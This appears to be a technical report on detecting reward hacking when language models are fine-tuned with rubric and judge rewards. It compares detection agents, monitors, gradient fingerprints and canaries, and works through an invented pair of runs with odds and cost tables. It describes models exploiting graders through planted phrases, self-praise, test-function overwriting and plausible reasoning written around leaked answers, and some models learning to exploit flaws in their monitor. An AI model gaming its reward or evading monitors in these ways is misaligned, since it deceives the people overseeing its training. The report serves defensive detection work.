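The Reward Hacking Detection Agent, from *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, searches for exploits that nobody has described to it. It is a language model with tools for reading a log, computing statistics, running Python code and recording hypotheses. For each sampled answer, the log holds the training step, the prompt, the answer, the total score and the task's criteria. The researchers removed the clean reward and the bonus, so the agent had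 roughly the same information as a customer with full logs.

In its successful runs, the agent compares answers from early, middle and late steps to find a feature that has become common. It then measures the share of answers with that feature at several steps, finds where the share begins to rise, and reads answers around that point more closely. It reports a step and its evidence, or ends without an alert if the checks rule out every suspicion.

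The table gives the onset step that each method reported for the six CHERRL runs in which the model exploited the bonus. The agent ran on Qwen3.5-plus. The next two columns show Claude Code, Anthropic's general coding agent, on Qwen3.5-plus and then on Claude Opus. The last method is a simple monitor, also on Qwen3.5-plus, that reads the trained model's reasoning and answers for three examples at each of 16 evenly spaced steps.

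| Run | Reference onset | Detection agent | Claude Code, same model | Claude Code, Opus | Simple monitor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VerInstruct, particular words | 116 | 132 | 220 | 151 | 169 |
| VerInstruct, fixed layout | 301 | 383 | 341 | 121 | 283 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 482 | 490 | 470 | 332 |
| HealthBench, warm closing phrase | 68 | 75 | 91 | 90 | No alert |
| HealthBench, particular words | 91 | 86 | 96 | 110 | No alert |
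| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 454 | 474 | 450 | No alert |
| Total distance from reference | – | 120 | 198 | 274 | 217 (three runs) |

The agent came within seven steps of the reference in four runs. Its largest error was 82 steps, on the slow-spreading layout, where the reference ranges from step 301 to step 443 depending on the thresholds.

The agent's lead over Claude Code on the same model comes from one run, the VerInstruct run that rewarded particular words. Without it, the agent's total error is 104 steps and Claude Code's is 94. The agent still does better over those five runs if only the distance outside each reference range counts, at 11 steps against 21. Six runs are too few to show that the specialised tools matter much, but they do show the value of comparing steps far apart in training, which the simple monitor cannot do. Giving the monitor the scores as well did not help.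 It missed the same three runs, and its total error on the others rose from 217 to 300 steps.

The researchers ran the agent on finished logs, so the step it reported doesn't show when a customer would have received a warning. It could use late answers, where an exploit is obvious, to recognise faint early traces. An agent checking a live job at step 130 would have only the faint traces, and the researchers didn't test how early it would notice them. When they limited the number of tool calls, the agent often placed the onset near the end of the run, where the exploit was most visible. In a development run with an older Qwen model, it compared little more than the first and last steps and reported step 631, the last one, for an exploit that began around step 116.

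The false-alarm rate is also unknown. All six test runs contained an exploit, so a detector that always raised an alarm would have caught every one. CHERRL also produced two runs in which the model never exploited the bonus, as well as runs trained on the clean reward, but reports no detector results for them. The rate matters because most jobs may be honest. If one run in 16 exploits its grader, as in Su's project, and the agent catches every such run but also flags 10% of honest ones, only about 40% of its alarms are correct. Checking a live job repeatedly would add chances of a false alarm.

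The agent is better at identifying when an exploit starts than at explaining what it is. Running on another Qwen model, Qwen3.5-397B, it placed the self-praise exploit on HealthBench one step from the reference but labelled it a formatting template. It also described the warm closing phrase as growing verbosity. A customer can start reading at the reported step and use an edit test to find out what the judge rewards.

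The agent costs about five cents per run, far less than expert grading. Its repeated estimates had a standard deviation of around eight steps, compared with more than 160 for the simple monitor. Claude Code on Opus varied slightly less, but it placed the layout exploit 180 steps too early, so agreement between repeats is weak evidence of accuracy.

### Detectors that need the model's weights

A model may copy a leaked answer and then write plausible reasoning around it, so someone reading the logs would notice little. A gradient fingerprint is based on the model's internal computation instead. For each prompt and answer, the method calculates how the weights would have to change to make that answer more likely. It does this only for small add-on matrices in five of the model's layers, then compresses the result to 1,024 numbers.

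A clustering algorithm then sorts the fingerprints into two groups. A strong language model, used in place of an expert, reads 16 typical answers from each group and identifies which group contains the answers that exploit the grader. Every other answer gets a score according to which group's centre is closer.

*Gradient Fingerprints* reports F1, which combines the share of flagged answers that exploited the grader with the share of exploiting answers that were flagged. Its method scored about 80% on AR-LSAT and on programming. TRACE, the method from *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, cuts the reasoning short and checks whether the model can already answer. It scored about 60% on both. A language model reading the reasoning scored about 40% on AR-LSAT and 10% on programming. On maths, fingerprints scored 77% at step 5, while the two baselines peaked at 53% and 43% in the early steps.

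These scores are hard to interpret because the paper doesn't specify whether exploiting or sound answers are the positive class for F1. If exploiting answers are the positive class and make up 78.3% of all answers, as on AR-LSAT at step 30, a detector that flags every answer gets an F1 of about 88%.

The method also breaks down once exploitation dominates. On maths, F1 fell to 16% at step 20, when more than 90% of answers were exploiting the hint. The algorithm still split the answers into two sizeable groups, although almost all belonged in one. On AR-LSAT, the method could not account for a third group that appeared by step 25.

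The group labelled as sound can still contain many exploiting answers. On programming, the language model judged 94% to 100% of the typical answers in that group to be sound, but only 55% to 59% of the group's answers passed when the researchers replaced the hint with a wrong one. About 9% of the other group's answers passed, so the method ranked the groups correctly. Filtering training data this way still helped, as further supervised training on the answers it kept raised true programming accuracy from 19.6% to 23.3%, while training on a random selection of correct answers lowered it to 15.9%.

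In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026), Deng, Huang and colleagues, a different group from SimHack's, look at training updates instead of individual answers. They subtract the starting weights from the weights at a later step and find the main direction of the change in each weight matrix. They then measure the cosine similarity between the directions at steps 20 and 80 to see whether training kept moving the same way.

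In a clean run on maths problems, the similarity averaged about 0.8 in nearly all parts of the model. In a run with leaked answers, it was roughly 0.2 lower, and in the worst layers it sometimes fell below 0.1. The paper describes the result as preliminary, and it covers only one 3-billion-parameter model on one dataset. The paper gives no alarm threshold or false-alarm rate.

The comparison also lacks an honest run that changes strategy. Sun and colleagues' model suddenly learned to write working programs after a long plateau, and it might have changed direction just as sharply. The exploiting run's reward reached about 0.9 within roughly 50 steps, so some of the drift between steps 20 and 80 may also come from training after the reward signal had mostly disappeared.

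### What a customer of a hosted service can use

A service that hosts a closed model gives customers answers and scores but not weights, gradients or internal activations, so they can't use gradient fingerprints or update directions. People who train an open-weight model on their own machines can use both, though fingerprints are slow. The paper reports 2.82 minutes per answer, or about 23.5 hours for 500 answers.

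| Method | What it needs | Usable with a hosted closed model? | Main weakness in the tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detection agent | Steps, prompts, answers, scores, criteria | Yes, if the customer can log answers | No false-alarm rate |
| Simple monitor | Prompts, reasoning, answers | Only if the service shows the reasoning | Missed three of six exploits |
| SimHack | Labelled answers from several earlier runs on the same prompts | Only with full training logs and control of the prompt order | Works only for a known exploit |
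| Gradient fingerprints | Weights at each checkpoint | No | Fails once exploitation dominates |
| Update directions | Starting weights and two checkpoints | No | One model, one dataset |

EleutherAI also lists canaries among the ideas it wants to test. A canary is an easily exploited problem placed in the evaluation set to show whether a model is increasingly exploiting graders. Canaries require only the model's validation answers, so they suit hosted services. In the Copernicus job, the customer could add a few questions about a topic that the policy never mentions and have the judge grade them with a deliberately lax prompt. Invented explanations would then earn full marks, and a rise in their number would be a warning.

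EleutherAI's own results suggest that canaries will work better for some models than for others. It fine-tuned models on examples of 13 types of exploit and tested them on 13 different ones. When the prompt asked for exploits, Qwen 3 32B and GPT-OSS 20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, each found about 35%. When it didn't, the GPT-OSS model still exploited about 25% of the cases, but the Qwen model exploited fewer than 5%. A Qwen model could therefore have learned to exploit the customer's own grader and still not exploit the canaries.

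The same Qwen 3 family did learn an exploit quickly in SimHack's runs, where a model could overwrite the test function on every problem. The difference may be that this one exploit worked on all of them, while EleutherAI's problems had many different exploits. A low exploitation rate with one grader is therefore weak evidence about the rate with another, even for the same model.

None of the detectors has been shown to work across both models and graders. SimHack's predictions carried over from a small Qwen3 model to a larger one, but only with the same prompts and loophole. The detection agent has been tested only on Qwen3-4B exploiting biases that the researchers planted. Gradient fingerprinting avoids part of the problem by sorting and labeling the answers afresh at each checkpoint, but the expert reading must be repeated each time.

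The stored data also limits what a log reader can find. The agent's tests used logs of training answers, whereas OpenAI and Azure store only validation answers. If a job stores 20 answers every 50 steps, the agent can date the start of an exploit only to within 50 steps. An exploit that appears in 10% of answers will be missing from about one stored set in eight.

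## Reading all the signs together in one worked run

The two runs in the table are invented. Both train the Copernicus security-review model, with half the reward from the label check and half from the judged explanation. Every 100 steps, the customer samples one answer to each of 200 validation prompts. For the independent score, an expert grades both parts of the same answers with the same formula, without seeing the grader's scores. The deviation is the within-prompt standard deviation of the total reward, from eight answers per prompt.

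| Step | Run | Label | Explanation | Total | Deviation | Independent score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 0 | B | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.22 | 0.52 |
| 100 | A | 0.61 | 0.55 | 0.58 | 0.21 | 0.55 |
| 100 | B | 0.66 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.20 | 0.58 |
| 200 | A | 0.58 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.10 | 0.47 |
| 200 | B | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.81 | 0.13 | 0.75 |
| 300 | A | 0.55 | 0.98 | 0.765 | 0.03 | 0.43 |
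| 300 | B | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.82 |

Between steps 100 and 200, the total jumps by 0.16 in run A and 0.19 in run B, and the deviation shrinks in both.

### Where the runs separate

At step 100, the runs look similar on every curve. Their independent scores differ by 0.03, which is less than the standard error of that difference, about 0.05 with 200 answers per run.

By step 200, the label score is 0.58 in run A and 0.82 in run B. Run B's score has risen by about five standard errors, so that model is learning the task. Run A's has fallen by 0.02, which could easily be chance, so the customer knows only that its label score has stalled while its explanation score has risen by 0.40. A stall in one part of the grade can be harmless, but labels and explanations both depend on reading the same policy.

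Run A's independent score at step 200 is much stronger evidence, even though at 0.47 it is only one standard error below its starting value. If the 0.19 rise in reward had been real improvement, the independent score would now be about 0.71, which is 0.24, or nearly five standard errors, higher than it is. Even at step 300 the score is only 1.8 standard errors below its start, so a customer waiting for a clear fall would not yet have seen one. AWS describes the same pattern of exploitation on Bedrock, where reward climbs while human grades fall or plateau.

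Because the expert uses the grader's formula, the customer can also work out which part of the reward is inflated. If the expert agrees with the reference labels, the label contributes 0.29 to run A's independent score at step 200. The remaining 0.18 implies an average explanation grade of 0.36, while the judge gave those explanations 0.90. In run B, the implied grade is 0.68 and the judge's is 0.80. Run B's judge may also have become slightly more lenient, since the reward rose by 0.34 over the whole run and the independent score by 0.30, but a sample of 200 answers is too small to distinguish that gap from chance.

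A reader who judged by the height of the reward would suspect the wrong run. Run B finishes at 0.89, above the 0.86 ceiling from the earlier example with expert answers, while run A never reaches that ceiling.

The deviation isn't much better by itself. Verma's *What Broke & Why* lists a collapsing reward deviation as one of five signals that tend to appear 30 to 100 steps before a failing run's reward visibly breaks. Verma advises choosing a threshold for each signal before training starts. That stops a customer from explaining away a bad reading later, but the same signals may also be common in healthy runs. A threshold of 0.10 would flag run A at step 200 and run B by step 300, and run A's reward also never breaks.

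Together, the deviation and the label score show that the model gives nearly all eight answers to a question the same label. If it mixed right and wrong labels on each question, a label score of 0.55 would give the total a deviation of about 0.25, but run A's is 0.03. The shared label is wrong for 45% of questions. A model that answered "yes" to everything would produce this pattern if 55% of the reference labels were "yes", which takes seconds to check by counting them. Run A is also unlikely to recover by itself, because GRPO can't correct a label that doesn't vary within a group.

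### Turning the signs into odds

A customer can combine the signs using each one's likelihood ratio, which is how many times more often the sign appears in exploiting runs than in honest ones. For each sign that appears, the customer multiplies the odds of exploitation, p/(1 − p), by that sign's ratio. The frequencies below are assumptions chosen to illustrate the method.

| Sign | Exploiting runs that show it | Honest runs that show it | Ratio if present | Ratio if absent |
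|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden jump in reward | 60% | 30% | 2 | 0.57 |
| Sub-score falls below its start | 60% | 10% | 6 | 0.44 |
| Independent score falls | 80% | 4% | 20 | 0.21 |

Suppose that one job in ten exploits its grader, so the starting odds are 1/9, or 0.11. In run A, the jump raises the odds to 0.22, the falling label score raises them to 1.33, and the falling independent score raises them to 26.7. The probability of exploitation therefore rises from 10% to 18%, then 57%, then 96%. Run B has the same jump, so its probability also rises to 18%. But both of its sub-scores rise, which lowers the probability to 9%, and its rising independent score lowers it to 2%.

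The 57% figure depends on a real fall in the label score, but with 200 answers the fall could still be chance. Scoring more answers would show whether the fall is real, and this would be easy because code can check the labels without an expert.

The calculation also wrongly treats the signs as independent. A single spreading strategy can cause the jump, the high reward and the shrinking deviation together. If the customer counted the last two as extra signs with a ratio of 2 each, both runs would go from 18% to 47%, even though those signs add almost no new information. The label and the independent score overlap too, because the label makes up half of the expert's grade. Suppose that among runs whose label score has really fallen, the independent score also falls in 90% of exploiting runs and 20% of honest ones. The last ratio is then 4.5 instead of 20, and run A ends at 86% instead of 96%.

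The starting probability matters most when the evidence is incomplete. One of Su's 16 runs exploited its judge, while *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* reports exploitation in six of eight settings, all eight with a planted bias. After a jump and a falling sub-score, the probability of exploitation is 44% starting from Su's rate and 97% starting from the planted-bias rate. A customer whose grader compares numbers with an answer key should start with a low probability, and one with an untested judge should start with a higher one.

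No published study appears to have measured these ratios for training curves. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* proves that the training record can't reveal exploitation of a fixed checker, which means every sign in that record has a ratio of 1. A falling label score can have a higher ratio because the label check draws on the customer's outside knowledge. It compares answers with trusted references, so a lower score is a real loss whatever the judge does. The ratio of 2 for a jump has less support, but setting it to 1 lowers run A's final probability only from 96% to 93%.

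*hacktrace* (2026) provides the closest measurements, though only for individual pieces of generated code. It reports each detector's recall, the share of exploits it catches, at false-positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. Dividing recall by the false-positive rate gives a likelihood ratio, so a detector that caught 60% of exploits at a 5% rate would have a ratio of 12. These ratios may not carry over from one loophole to another. A Qwen3-8B monitor scored 0.995 at ranking exploiting code above honest code when the tests were read-only, but 0.672 when the model could edit the tests, on a scale where 0.5 appears to be chance.

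### Which checks come first

The cheapest checks should come first, because they can clear many honest runs before an expert has to read anything.

| Check | Rough cost | Result that justifies continuing | Result that justifies more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error counts and sub-score curves | Minutes | All parts rise, or a repaired format explains the jump | One part stalls or falls while another soars: read answers |
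| Reading 20 answers from before the rise and 20 from after | Under an hour | The later answers are specific and varied | They share a sentence or heading that the earlier ones lack: pause |
| Edit test or swap test with the training grader | A few hundred judge calls | Scores depend on the content | Irrelevant text raises scores, or swapped answers keep them: pause and grade more answers |
| Independent score on 200 answers | About a day of expert time | The score rises with the reward | It stays flat or falls: stop and repair the grader |

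The customer needs a baseline for most of these checks. In *What's New in Microsoft Foundry Fine-Tuning*, Microsoft (2026) recommends evaluating 10 to 100 examples before training and inspecting outputs throughout the job. That many examples are enough to catch gross problems, but the independent score needs more answers. On Azure, the customer can easily read answers during the run by opening the stored evaluation.

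People can recognise an exploit fairly reliably once they know what it looks like. Five of the researchers behind the planted-bias experiments each labelled 120 answers as showing no shortcut, a weak one or a dominant one, without knowing the training step or the reward. On average, two labellers agreed on 85% of answers, and all but one of the disagreements were between neighbouring labels. But they had been given a definition of the shortcut, and a customer who doesn't know what to look for will probably do worse. A sample of twenty answers can also miss an exploit that is still rare.

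In run A, the label curve at step 200 justifies reading answers immediately. If the later explanations all mention the Security Portal, the customer should pause the run and do the edit test. If adding the Security Portal sentence to old explanations raises their scores, an expert should grade the 200 answers, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes each. In OpenAI's sample event, one training step took about 12 minutes. At that rate, continuing from step 200 to step 300 would take about 20 hours. According to its documentation, OpenAI bills only for time in the core training loop, so a pause should delay the job without adding to the bill.

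A mixed result justifies more grading. If the independent score at step 200 had been 0.60, it would be 1.6 standard errors above its starting value and 2.2 standard errors below the 0.71 expected from real improvement. Grading another 200 answers would show whether the model was learning something as well as exploiting the judge.

If the customer stops training, they can test a repaired grader on the stored answers. Run A's expert grades fell from 0.55 at step 100 to 0.43 at step 300, so a repaired grader should also score the step-300 answers lower. The current grader scores them higher, at 0.765 compared with 0.58 at step 100. Training should then restart from the original model or a checkpoint from before the rise, because the step-300 model no longer varies its labels enough to improve them.

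Amazon's *Best practices for multi-turn reinforcement learning in Amazon SageMaker AI* describes training an agent whose benchmark read the final answer only from one tag, while the reward function also accepted another. The model learned to drop the tag the benchmark needed, and the reward climbed while the benchmark score fell. Repairs can be small, and Amazon advises changing one thing at a time and watching 25 to 50 steps before the next decision. It also warns that SageMaker's own evaluation job uses the customer's reward function, so the job would have given this model a good score.

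### What false alarms and missed exploits cost

The evidence a customer needs before stopping a run depends on what each mistake costs. Suppose that pausing to have an expert grade 200 answers costs $1,500, stopping an honest run to rework a sound grader costs $12,000, and releasing a model that exploits its grader costs $20,000. Under the same assumed frequencies, expert grading catches 80% of exploiting runs and wrongly flags 4% of honest ones. The table gives the expected cost of each choice.

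| Probability of exploitation | Continue without grading | Pause and grade | Stop and repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | $2,000 | $2,300 | $10,800 |
| 18% | $3,600 | $2,600 | $9,800 |
| 57% | $11,400 | $4,000 | $5,100 |
| 96% | $19,300 | Already done | $400 |

At these prices, pausing is the cheapest choice when the probability of exploitation is between about 12% and 65%. Run A is in that range after its jump and again after its label score falls. Run B's jump alone would also justify a pause, but its rising sub-scores lower the probability to 9%, where continuing is cheaper. If releasing a bad model would cost $100,000, as it might for a medical product, the lower threshold drops to about 2.5%, so that customer should grade answers at planned checkpoints even when no curve looks suspicious.

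The services' own limits catch only some of this. AWS lists falling validation performance and an exhausted budget among the conditions for stopping a SageMaker job. Run A's validation reward rises throughout, so only the budget would have stopped it. Microsoft's pause at $5,000 likewise limits only the money wasted on a bad run.

A false alarm can also lead the customer to fix the wrong fault. In another of Amazon's runs, the training reward stalled at about 3.7 out of 5 while the validation reward dropped, and the trained model did worse than the untrained one on the external benchmark. The agent's transcripts showed that the worked example in the prompt used the wrong tag and left out a field that the reference data required. Amazon corrected the example and dropped the field, which the model had no way to answer. Its later model's success rate on the benchmark rose by 13%. Stopping was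 the right decision, but a customer who assumed exploitation and only tightened the reward function would have left the misleading example in place.

False alarms do more harm when the response is automatic. *Steering RL Training* compares penalising the answers that a monitor flags with screening them out of training. Penalties reduced exploitation more, but they also did more damage to coding performance when the monitor was less accurate. Some models learned to exploit flaws in the monitor, which is a good reason to keep the independent score out of the reward even after it has revealed an exploit. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), a study of game-playing and simulated-robot agents, also identifies the harm from false positives as a practical obstacle. Its countermeasures reduced exploitation by up to 54.6% in controlled settings.
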